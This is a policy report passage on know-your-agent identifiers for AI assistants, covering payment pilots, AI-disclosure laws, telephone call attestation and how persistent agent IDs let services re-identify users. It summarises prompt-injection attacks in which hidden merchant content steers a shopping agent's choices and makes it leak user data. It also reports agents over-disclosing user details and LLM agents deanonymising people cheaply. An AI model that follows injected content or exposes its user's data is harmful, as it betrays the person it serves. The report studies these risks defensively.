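On September 10, 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun work on a shared framework. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies want to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, test agents against common security and behaviour requirements, and continuously monitor the agents' transactions. A deployer could then avoid proving the same things to each network,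 though the networks would still make their own checks and decisions. The work runs through BuildFin.ai, a platform set up by Singapore's central bank.

The first part does not specify whom the link must identify, so linking an agent to either a company or Hanna would meet the requirement. This matters more for her privacy than anything else in the announcement. A link to the deployer is enough to report a faulty agent, while a link to the cardholder, if the networks shared it, would give wallets and card companies a common way to track her.

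The framework is an agreement to work on a design, and it has no results to judge yet. Common data fields for identifying agents don't exist yet either. EMVCo, which writes the technical standards for payment cards, put a draft framework for agent payments out for comment until September 30, 2026. It said only that it "may consider" such fields in later publications.

Two pilots have gone further. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, described them on November 20:

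- Visa runs a live pilot with two companies that make invoicing and payment software, BILL and Billtrust. When an agent starts to pay an invoice that the buyer has approved, Billtrust uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to authenticate it. The agent then has BILL complete the payment.
- Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, has completed the first phase of a test with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could ask to exchange currency. An agent on the Kinexys side checked its identity and compared each request with a signed mandate. It could then make the trade, refuse it or pass it to a human.

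Daly gives no volumes, error rates or fraud losses for either pilot, so the pilots show that the checks can run, but not whether they prevent harm. They are also easy cases because the participants are businesses that know each other, and the Hyundai Card test involved only one agent on each side. Neither pilot involved an unknown agent at a shop's website, or a consumer who would prefer the shop not to recognise her.

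### When Hanna disputes the charge

Suppose Hanna finds a railway charge on her statement and complains to her bank. The records can settle who sent the agent and what it was allowed to do. The agent's signature shows whose product visited the site. The passkey approval shows that someone unlocked Hanna's device to authorise the purchase. This is good evidence that it was Hanna, though her flatmate may know the PIN. The instruction or mandate shows the spending limit. If it was £60 and the ticket cost £84, one of the companies that should have checked the limit made a mistake.

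With AP2, an investigator would recompute the hash of the railway company's offer, then check that both mandates and both receipts match. A card network could compare the ticket Hanna approved with the one she is complaining about. AP2 leaves it to others to decide who bears the loss and how long anyone must keep the records.

The records are much less useful if the assistant chose badly within the limits. It might buy a £58 ticket with three changes when a direct train cost £59, and every signature would be valid. The assistant may also have misstated what Hanna wanted. If she said "about £60" and it wrote £90, the record shows a £90 limit, which she may have approved without reading closely. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* offers signed proof of intent as the protection against an agent that hallucinates a purchase. This works well when Hanna sees the finished purchase, but if she is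 asleep, it only keeps the mistake within the limits she signed.

Manipulation is even harder to detect from the signatures. A prompt injection hidden in the railway company's page might make the assistant choose the flexible fare. Without forging anything, an attacker may be able to change what the agent reads before it prepares the mandate, so that the user or the agent signs a purchase the user never wanted. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they built. They also cite an earlier experiment in which malicious content changed an AP2-style agent's product rankings and made it leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

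Other schemes have the same gap. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) observes that they authenticate the parties or link documents without inspecting the content merchants supply. It classes Verifiable Intent as proof for disputes, not as prevention. To find out why the assistant chose the flexible fare, an investigator would need the pages it read and the steps it took. The deployer might have those in its logs, and an instance identifier on the payment would point to the right records. The deployer could probably also find them from Hanna's account and the time of purchase.

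Better records can also work against the customer. Visa promotes its protocol to merchants partly as a way to reduce chargebacks, which are payments that a bank takes back from a merchant after a customer complains. If hidden text led Hanna to approve a fare she didn't need, the railway company can produce her signed approval, and she has to argue that something went wrong before she gave it, which is much harder to prove under these schemes than the approval itself.

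### What does the bank not already know?

Hanna's bank checked her identity when she opened her account, so it can trace any charge on her card to her. An agent ID adds nothing to that link. If the police want to know who paid for the ticket, they can ask the bank, as they could before agents existed.

The bank does learn from the ID that software made the payment. Lev Brodsky, the technology chief of a European payments company, gives Daly the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using a website. Such a purchase looks like fraud but is normal for an agent. A bank that recognises an approved agent can avoid blocking the payment, and can be more suspicious of the same pattern from an unidentified program.

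It also helps to find faults that affect many customers. Suppose an update makes a travel assistant buy every ticket twice, and 400 of its users have accounts at nine different banks. Each bank gets about 44 complaints and knows who is complaining, but may not notice that these customers all use the same assistant. Visa can see that the payments came from one registered agent and could suspend it. To do this, Visa needs to know the product and the deployer, but not Hanna's name or an identifier for her instance.

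An ID gives the merchant more new information about people than it gives the bank. Someone who buys a train ticket online usually gives the railway company a name and email address anyway, so the company learns little more from the ID at purchase. It learns more while the agent is still browsing, when the visitor might otherwise be anonymous. There is therefore a fairly good case for identifying the agent in card payments, but a much weaker one for also passing the consumer's identity to the merchant.

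### Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet

A cryptocurrency wallet is software that holds the private key to funds on a blockchain. Any person or agent can create one in seconds without giving a name. The wallet's address is an identifier, but no bank has checked who is behind it. Protocols such as Coinbase's x402 let an agent pay a website from a wallet. The website answers the agent's request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed payment. The payment is often in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Cloudflare has built x402 into its toolkit for agent developers, according to Lohe and Allen.

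In this setting, an ID linked to a verified person would serve the same purpose as the bank's identity check for a card. It might be the only way to trace the payment to anyone responsible. It would also reduce privacy more than an ID on a card payment would, because it would name someone whom no institution in the transaction had identified.

Identifying a payer depends on whether anyone has checked who they are, not on whether the payment uses a blockchain. In the Kinexys test, the money was in a blockchain account, but J.P. Morgan knew the account belonged to Hyundai Card. Many people buy cryptocurrency from an exchange that has checked their identity, so an investigator may be able to trace a wallet through the exchange. This is slower and less certain, and it doesn't work if the payer received the funds from another anonymous wallet.

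AP2 is meant to work with stablecoins as well as cards, and a signed mandate could show that an agent stayed within its user's limits. The mandate wouldn't supply the rest of the card system, such as a bank that can reverse the charge. If Hanna's assistant paid for the wrong ticket from a stablecoin wallet, she could prove what she had authorised but would still depend on the railway company to refund her.

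The railway company would have little reason to ask her assistant for an ID. Because the payment carries no risk of a chargeback, the company is safer accepting it from an unknown payer than accepting a card. An ID would mostly benefit people outside the sale, such as someone whose stolen funds paid for the ticket, so the law would probably have to require assistants to show one.

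## What does an ID do when an agent contacts a person?

When Hanna's assistant buys her train ticket, the railway company's software can check the assistant's signature in a fraction of a second. When the assistant phones the restaurant, the person who answers takes bookings on paper and can't check a signature. They know only what the assistant tells them and what their phone displays.

An ID on a phone call may never reach the person who answers. In Chan and colleagues' scam-call scenario, only the telephone company sees the ID, so it helps the police later but doesn't protect the victim during the call.

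### An AI, or this AI?

If the assistant opens with "I'm an AI assistant", the person at the restaurant knows they aren't talking to a human, so they can skip the small talk and repeat the time twice. But if they find the next morning that the assistant booked six tables instead of one, the notice doesn't help them identify it, because any AI assistant could say the same thing. They need somebody to contact, such as Hanna or the deployer.

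As with a payment, an instance identifier would add little when one restaurant complains about a call, because the deployer could probably find the conversation from the restaurant's phone number and the time of the call. It would be more useful when forty restaurants complain and someone has to work out whether one faulty assistant called them all.

Lawmakers have mostly worked on notice that the person is dealing with a machine. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) begins with Duplex, a 2018 Google system that could phone a restaurant and book a table, with "ums" and pauses like a person's. The receptionist was unlikely to realise it was a machine unless Google disclosed it.

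### What disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. They must design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that people must be told by the start of the first interaction, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's Digital Omnibus package postponed some duties under the Act, but most of Article 50 took effect on time, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

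In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, accepts "This is an AI-powered assistant" as a spoken notice that a person is talking to AI, but considers "I am a digital assistant" too general. It also recommends repeating the notice during long conversations.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers should design agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things so that they disclose both that they are AI and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The passage doesn't mention an instance identifier, and "I'm an AI assistant calling for Hanna" would seem to satisfy it.

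The guidelines call for the least and most revealing items in the earlier list of what an ID might contain, a bare notice and the user's name, but skip almost everything in between. This hardly matters for a restaurant, since a booking needs a name. It would matter more if Hanna's assistant phoned letting agents to ask whether they accept tenants with debts, or clinics to ask what a particular test costs, because she could have asked those questions herself without giving a name.

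A court might disagree with the Commission here. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that the Act never mentions agents, and that Article 50 covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines extend this to agents that are merely capable of it. The Commission's web page for the text, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted.

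Hanna, as a private user, has no duties under Article 50, but the company that supplies her assistant does. Article 50 also applies to open-source systems, though somebody who runs one at home can presumably delete the notice. It doesn't cover exchanges between machines that never reach a person, so the purchase on the railway company's website would fall outside it. (A call to a restaurant in Leeds falls outside it too, because Leeds isn't in the EU. A company that also sells its assistant in Dublin will probably build in the notice for everyone.)

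California's bot law, S.B. 1001, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits online bots from marketing or electioneering without disclosing that they aren't human. *Everything Is Not Terminator* explains that this disclosure is all the owner needs to comply. Booking a table is neither marketing nor electioneering, so the law wouldn't apply if Hanna's assistant called a restaurant in San Francisco to reserve one.

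Neither law requires an instance ID. A deployer could meet its duty under the text of Article 50 by having all its customers' assistants play the same recorded sentence, and listeners could not tell from it which assistant had contacted them.

### Do agents disclose themselves?

The best survey so far, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), predates the EU rule. It documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is an AI. The business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers.

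Websites are little better able than people to tell when they are dealing with an agent. Seven of the agents publish a stable name and a range of network addresses that sites can use to recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and use home or local network addresses, so that they look like human visitors. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself.

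Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test how the agents behave. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An agent without a documented practice may still announce itself on every call, so the count is better evidence of what companies publish than of what agents tell the people they contact. The count also doesn't reflect any changes to these products since August 2026, when a missing notice became grounds for a fine in Europe.

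### How American telephone companies sign calls

The closest thing to a real test of IDs for callers is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that American telephone companies use against spoofing, which means displaying a false number to the person who answers. The description by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, in FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), comes down to this:

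1. The company that puts the call onto the network creates a small record. It contains the company's name, the calling number and a grade, called an attestation level, for how much the company knows about its customer.
2. The company signs the record and sends it along with the call, together with the location of the public key.
3. The company at the other end checks the signature. It can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

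To sign calls, a telephone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. Certificates expire, and an industry body can revoke a company's permission to get new ones.

The last column of the table comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells robocall prevention and collects its data from hundreds of telephone companies.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Robocalls among calls at this level |
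|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It can't meet the conditions for A or B, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls. A call with an A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a call with a C, so the grade carries some information.

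Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded since its series began in April 2021. One reason many calls arrive without one is that the system works only on internet-based telephone networks.

### Why an A does not make a caller honest

Telephone companies often give an A rating to calls that don't qualify for it. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice and displayed a number the caller had no right to use. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the number.

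The FCC cites several industry figures that suggest this wasn't an isolated case. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls spoofing the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for telephone companies, examined calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain top-tier companies had given an A to about 8% of their calls from such numbers, while the other companies had given an A to 57% of theirs. These organisations want stricter rules or sell products that would benefit from them, but TransNexus found a similar pattern in August 2026. The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of all the calls they signed.

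The FCC seems undecided about why calls get the wrong grade. It calls vague rules the "primary cause" in one paragraph and dishonest telephone companies the "main driver" in the next. It also says companies can get the grade wrong innocently, because telephone service often passes through resellers and the company that signs the call may know the reseller but not the caller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three levels into its rules and to require the companies that deal directly with callers to decide the grade.

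Perfect grading would stop spoofing but not fraud. A swindler who registers a real company and rents a number in its name is entitled to an A, because the grade covers the caller's right to use the number, not the caller's intentions. I think this is the more important problem for agent IDs, because better vetting by the telephone company can't remove it.

An agent ID would have the same weakness, because the deployer would be signing IDs for its own paying customers. Deployers also resell each other's systems, so there may be several companies between the one that signs and the user.

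If Hanna were eating in Boston, the telephone service's customer would be her assistant's deployer. An A attestation would show only that the service knows the deployer and that the deployer may use the number, and would reveal nothing about Hanna or the instance. That is enough information for a complaint about a botched booking.

The American system does give the regulator somebody to punish. The FCC (2026) announced on 2 September that it had effectively cut 14 telephone companies off from US networks for breaking its robocall rules, and gave all the others two days to start blocking their traffic. It didn't need to identify any callers to do this. The same approach would work on deployers, but with the same drawback that honest customers of a banned company lose their calls too.

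### What would the person who answers do with an ID?

People may ignore an agent's ID. Chan and colleagues expect this because internet users sometimes ignore signs that a website is untrustworthy. Other people may read too much into the ID. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome's address bar in 2023, partly because many users thought it meant that a site was safe, when it only meant that the connection was encrypted. A receptionist who hears "verified assistant" could easily make the same mistake.

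Because users may overlook an invalid certificate, browsers check for one and block the site or warn about it. Telephone companies and personal assistants could screen agents in the same way. But most of what an ID might contain is a matter of degree, unlike a certificate's validity. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear what information would justify turning an AI system away.

In the American figures for August 2026, 33.8% of calls arrived with an A. Out of 1,000 calls, that is 338, including about 5 robocalls. The other 662 include about 27 robocalls. A restaurant that answered only calls with an A would therefore avoid about 27 robocalls but miss about 635 other calls, many of them from customers.

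An incident record is also hard to interpret without knowing how many bookings it covers. Suppose the ID shows that Hanna's assistant has been involved in two no-shows. The restaurant should worry if the assistant has made only four bookings, but two no-shows in three hundred is probably a better record than most human customers have. Test results are hard to interpret too, because an assistant that scores well in a laboratory may not do as well on a noisy phone line.

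The information may also be out of date. OpenAI, for example, did not revise its GPT-4 system card through several new versions of the model. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to catch this. Audits would help with documents that cover a whole system, but nobody will audit every instance's record.

An ID is much more useful when the caller wants something valuable. If an AI phones Hanna, claims to be calling from her bank and asks her to move her savings, she needs to know whether the bank sent it. The FCC proposed in October 2025 that telephone companies which show customers an A grade for a call should also send the caller's verified identity to the phone. That would help Hanna, provided that the verification is more reliable than the grading has been. She needs proof of which organisation is behind the call, but knowing which of the bank's thousand instances is speaking would not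 change her decision.

### Rules for bots can unmask people

Enforcing a rule about bots can also harm people who don't use them. Lamo and Calo imagine a Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of the politicians, who is up for re-election, decides that the account is a bot and reports it under a disclosure law. To investigate, the prosecutor has to find out who is behind the account. If a person has been writing the posts herself, she has to come forward to prove that she is human, and so loses her anonymity.

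American law strongly protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned campaign literature without the name and address of its issuer. A law that only requires bots to be identified as bots looks harmless by comparison, so Lamo and Calo focus on its enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had raised a related objection to California's bill in 2018 on behalf of the people who write bots.

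When Lamo and Calo wrote, a person suspected of being a bot could usually prove otherwise by holding a conversation. They predicted that this defence would weaken as bots improved, and it has. They also worried that compulsory labels would make all bot speech easy to find and block, including for foreign governments that dislike it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly warns that careless labelling laws may silence the people they are meant to protect.

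One reply is that whoever keeps the record linking an agent to its operator could reveal the operator's identity only after a complaint. Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position could then pursue the operator, while operators whose agents harm nobody would stay anonymous.

If filing a complaint is enough to open a record in a registry of agents, the politician will file one. Lamo and Calo describe a stricter test that American courts use in defamation cases. Under the *Dendrite* standard, named after a New Jersey case, the plaintiff must notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to the plaintiff against the risk of unmasking the speaker. A registry could apply the same test before opening a record.

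Even so, the seal protects only people who have an agent with an ID. The woman behind the Twitter account has neither, and she is accused of failing to show an ID or a label. She needs a way to prove that she is a person without revealing which person. Lamo and Calo knew of no such mechanism in 2019. Proof-of-personhood systems now aim to provide one, but as Lamo and Calo also point out, a prosecutor doesn't have to accept a platform's word that she is a person. They want the law to specify an accepted way to prove compliance anonymously, and suggest penalties for people who use false reports to silence someone.

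The objection is weak against a rule for restaurant bookings, because courts generally give commercial speech less protection. Lamo and Calo suggest that legislatures might start with commercial bots. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on the California law, recommends widening the law's commercial part and avoiding the appearance of targeting political content. The objection is serious for a rule that covers online posts and messages, and a single rule for all contact with people would cover those as well as bookings.

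### What the restaurant needs to know

When Hanna's assistant calls a restaurant in Leeds to book a table, it should first disclose that it is an AI. It then has to give the day, the time, the number of people and a name for the booking, which can be "Hanna" or an invented one. It should also leave a phone number that reaches her or the assistant, in case the restaurant has to cancel. The restaurant can check that number by calling it, but would have no such way to check a certificate.

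The deployer's name would be useful if something goes wrong with the call itself, for instance if the assistant calls back every ten minutes. The assistant could give the name on request or text it with the confirmation.

The restaurant doesn't need Hanna's surname, her address, the time of her train, the name of the person she is meeting or a system card. The assistant should mention an allergy only if it affects what the restaurant cooks for her, and should leave out the rest of her medical history even if it has that history in memory.

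No-shows are the best reason for a restaurant to want to identify an AI assistant that books a table. A deposit of £10 a head would cover some of the loss without identifying the assistant. A restaurant that won't take deposits can use phone numbers to recognise callers responsible for earlier no-shows, as it does with people.

This makes the deployer's choice of phone numbers important. If all its customers' assistants call from one number, a restaurant that blocks the number after two no-shows also turns away every other customer. If each customer's assistant has its own permanent number, the number works much like an instance identifier, and restaurants that share a booking system can use it to see where Hanna eats. The deployer could instead give her assistant a different number for each restaurant and use it for every call there. The restaurant in Leeds could then refuse her third booking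 without learning where else she eats.

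## How much can others learn about a person from their agent's ID?

Suppose Hanna's assistant has one permanent identifier, the random string `k7f2`, and shows it to every service it uses. On Monday it asks a pharmacy's website about a thyroid medicine. On Tuesday it reads a debt charity's page on missed rent, and on Wednesday it buys her a train ticket to Leeds. Of the three, only the railway company knows that `k7f2` is Hanna's assistant, because the ticket is in her name.

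If the three compare records, they all learn Hanna's name. They can then link it to everything `k7f2` did before Wednesday and everything it does afterwards, so being more careful on Thursday won't stop them from linking Monday's question to her.

### Cookies and advertising identifiers

Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise them later. The browser returns it only to the domain that set it, so a pharmacy and a railway company can't simply match their cookies. Advertising companies get around this by placing content on both sites and reading their own cookie at each. People can delete cookies, and some browsers block the ones that outside companies set.

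An advertising identifier is closer to a permanent agent ID. A phone's operating system gives the same identifying string to every app, so companies can match their records directly. The phone's owner can reset the string or switch it off. An agent ID may be harder to reset, because a service that requires an ID might distrust one with no history.

*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) describes numbers that people use everywhere for life, such as the US Social Security number, as "universal join keys" and argues for phasing them out. Some designs would give agents similar identifiers. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an identifier that stays the same across systems and that anyone can look up on a blockchain. This helps agents recognise impostors, but it also lets every service use the same key to join its records to everyone else's.

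### Three facts in a city of 8 million

Say Hanna lives in a city of 8 million people, and the pooled records show three facts about the user of `k7f2`: she takes a certain medicine, she travels to Leeds on Fridays and she is behind with her rent. Suppose each fact is true of one resident in 200, and that the facts are independent, meaning that one says nothing about the others. Then the number of people who fit shrinks like this:

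- The medicine: 8,000,000 ÷ 200 = 40,000 people
- The medicine and the trips: 40,000 ÷ 200 = 200 people
- All three: 200 ÷ 200 = 1 person

That leaves, on average, about one person besides Hanna who also fits. The chance that nobody else fits is e⁻¹, or 37%. An observer who picks at random from everyone who fits would be right 63% of the time. A fourth fact of the same kind would raise that to over 99%.

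In one respect, the calculation overstates what most observers could learn, because it assumes they have a list of which residents fit each fact, and few do.

Now suppose the assistant uses a new identifier for every session, so the pharmacy, the charity and the railway company each see a different one. Their databases hold the same three facts as before, but each fact fits about 40,000 people, and the identifiers don't show that the records concern one person. The railway company still has Hanna's name but can connect it only to the trip.

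The assumption of independence can fail in Hanna's favour, leaving more people who match than the calculation suggests. If the rent were replaced with a table booked near Leeds station, and one in four of the Friday travellers booked one, the 200 remaining people would fall only to 50. Facts that rarely go together leave fewer people than the calculation suggests.

An observer can also link the sessions without the identifier if the assistant gives the same phone number or pays with the same card token each time. The observer may also recognise her by her habits. *Expanding the attack surface* tested attacks that identify people from their behaviour in location and grocery-shopping data, and found that accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

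Some observers can learn about a person without seeing their agent's ID. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers someone who monitors an agent's encrypted traffic and sees only which domains it visits. Patterns that recur across sessions can reveal lasting traits of the user. *SPILLage* (2026) reports that researchers have inferred health conditions and political orientation from the order and timing of such visits. A new ID therefore helps most when an agent's errands have little else in common.

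### How many purchases single out a person?

The best-known evidence on purchases is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), which used three months of card records for 1.1 million people at 10,000 shops in one country. The records showed the shop, day and price of each purchase, but no names or account numbers. Every purchase on the same card also carried the same random number, according to MIT Media Lab's summary of the study. A permanent agent ID would link an agent's purchases in the same way.

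De Montjoye and colleagues then asked how often a few known purchases matched only one person. Suppose you know that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant the next day. If only one random number appears in both places on those days, it is his, and you can read the rest of his purchases. Four randomly chosen purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people.

Knowing roughly what each purchase cost raised the share by 22% on average. For a purchase of $15.13, for example, the observer knew only that the price was between $5 and $16. With four purchases, the share was already too high to rise by 22%, so price must help most when the observer knows fewer purchases.

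Blurring the data gave little protection once enough purchases were known. De Montjoye and colleagues grouped shops into clusters of 350 and dates into periods of 15 days. Four purchases with approximate prices then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. An assistant that shops every day would make ten purchases within ten days. People on high incomes were easier to single out. In more detailed data, four purchases identified 93% of them, compared with 88% of people on low incomes.

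This experiment showed that someone who already knows four of your purchases can find the others, but it didn't identify anyone by name. Researchers disagree about whether such data can be anonymised and remain useful. Sánchez and co-authors reported doing so with a synthetic dataset, and de Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the dataset did not resemble modern data with many details about each person.

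### Does it still work in a larger population?

A match that is unique among 1.1 million people may not be unique among 60 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four location points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The proven minimum was 22% with four points and 87% with five.

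*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a general method for predicting how the share of people a technique identifies correctly falls as the population grows. In the paper's example, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Forecasts for populations ten times as large as those measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points.

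The forecast depends on two numbers. One is entropy, the average amount of information in the facts, usually measured in bits. A fact that is true of one person in 200 carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Three such facts carry 22.9 bits, and 2²²·⁹ is about 8 million, so this is the city calculation expressed in bits. A popular rule of thumb is that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth.

Rocher and colleagues show that this rule can be badly wrong because it treats every combination of facts as equally common, when many people share the common combinations and a few have rare ones. The second number, which they call tail complexity, describes this unevenness. With 40 bits of information, the model identifies between 45% and 99% of the world's population, depending on tail complexity.

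Identification techniques also differ a lot in how well they scale. Recognising people by their writing style works in small groups but gets much worse beyond about 100 to 1,000 people. Simple browser fingerprints, which combine details such as time zone, screen size and installed fonts, would correctly identify 75% of 4 billion devices, according to a forecast from 5.5 million fingerprints. Rocher and colleagues suggest using this forecasting method to check advertising trackers. It could also be used on agents' records, which none of these studies measured. Those records are probably more like card purchases than writing style, and if so, they would still identify people in large populations.

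### Language models can find the name

Matching a unique record to a name used to take a skilled person hours of searching. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave that work to AI agents.

The experiment whose data most resembles an agent's history used search logs that AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of names. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed the histories in which people had searched for themselves by name, then picked 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose promising histories, the result isn't a success rate for ordinary ones. But anyone who links a history to a name can also see that person's searches about illness, debt or a family crisis.

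Identifying people is also cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then asked an agent to work out who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. This cost between $1 and $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues warn that these users were easier to identify than most people, because they had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn pages and so weren't trying to hide.

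In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real home and work addresses of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. AI agents given this data named 18 of the volunteers correctly and one incorrectly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The deliveries, taxi rides and restaurant bookings an assistant arranges could also reveal its user's home and work addresses.

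People with a small public presence seem to be much harder to name. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on people who had answered questions about themselves publicly on Reddit, and the best models named 47% to 48% of them. In 1,250 real interviews from another source, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, though there may be others they couldn't verify.

A low success rate may still be useful to an attacker who knows which answers to trust. In six of the setups that Wen and Li tested, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, but 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high-confidence were correct.

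None of these experiments used records that services had pooled through an agent's ID. Such records could be easier to work with than forum posts because they include dates, places and prices. They could also be harder to work with, because a list of purchases contains no anecdotes about someone's job.

### One record per session, per call or per message

The amount of information others can pool about a person depends on how often services ask for their agent's ID. He et al. call the set of actions for which a system keeps a verified record the "accountability surface". The table compares its possible settings.

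| When the agent proves its identity | What the service can attribute | What a permanent identifier links |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing through the ID | Nothing through the ID |
| Once per session | The visit as a whole | One visit to the next |
| At each call, such as a search or booking request | Each request | The requests from all visits, in order |
| At each message | Each message | The messages from all visits |

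If Hanna's assistant visits the railway site on three evenings and makes twelve requests each time, the company gets three verified records in the second row and 36 in the third. China's national scheme checks each call to services that require accountability and lets other services accept calls without proof. One advantage of checking each call is that if the authorities revoke an agent's credential, it stops working at the next call that a service checks. The services keep the records for audits or lawsuits, and He and colleagues call the result a "distributed, subpoenable metadata corpus".

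For Hanna, how long the identifier lasts probably matters more than how often the assistant shows it. If the identifier is permanent, one record per session is enough to link all her visits. If it changes each evening, twelve records mainly add proof and reveal little more about her, because the railway company's own server logs already show which requests arrive in the same session.

He and colleagues concede that their scheme doesn't stop services from linking an agent's activity. Each agent has a public identifier, similar to an email address, that is the same for every service. Services that collude can use it to combine their records and build a profile of everything the agent did with them. He and colleagues say they designed it this way because others need a stable address to reach the agent.

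They describe two limits on the harm. The profile is tied to an agent and doesn't name its principal, and identifying the principal doesn't by itself expose the person's other agents to the services, except for sub-agents that share a key. But an agent that books one household's appointments reveals the household through the bookings themselves, and they say no identity architecture can prevent this. That is true of a single booking that includes a home address. A pattern that emerges only after fifty bookings is different, because someone must first link the bookings, and the permanent identifier makes that easy.

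### What could an observer do with the profile?

An observer could use an agent's ID to set prices. Suppose a hotel in Dublin sees Hanna's assistant, `k7f2`, check the same weekend four times and raises its offer from €160 to €190. The assistant could check again under a new identifier, unless the hotel requires a permanent one. This example is conjecture, but merchants have an obvious interest in such pricing. Mastercard's guide already lists personalised prices as one reason to keep a record of each consumer.

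Advertising is the use with the clearest precedent, since cookies and advertising identifiers exist largely to support it. With agent IDs, an advertiser might target the assistant itself. Chan and colleagues expect businesses to try to get particular instances to buy or recommend their products, and political actors to try to influence how users vote. They also mention that governments might try to impose rules on particular instances. They argue that these risks exist but report no cases of them.

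Evidence supports parts of the argument. The AP2-style experiment described earlier showed that malicious content can steer a shopping agent. *SPILLage* found that agents also disclose more about their users than they should on live websites that nobody has tampered with. *AgentTell* (2026) examines a subtler leak, in which an agent looks up its user's staff record and then searches another site for relevant resources. The second site's operator might infer the user's occupation from what the agent does there.

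Sellers can manipulate an agent without knowing its ID, but an ID could make the manipulation more precise. A seller who recognises `k7f2` could reuse the wording that persuaded that agent last time. Over a year of visits, the seller could keep testing different wordings on the same customer's assistant. None of the studies in this report tested whether this works better than showing every agent the same persuasive text.

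Services could also rank users. A shop might find that assistants ordering at three in the morning are more often involved in disputed payments, and start refusing them. Nurses on night shifts would then lose access for a reason unrelated to their honesty. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English. They add that acting on such information could be unjust even where it does predict fraud. Keeping the identifier anonymous doesn't protect Hanna, because the shop can refuse `k7f2` without knowing her name.

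### Is an agent's identifier personal data in the EU?

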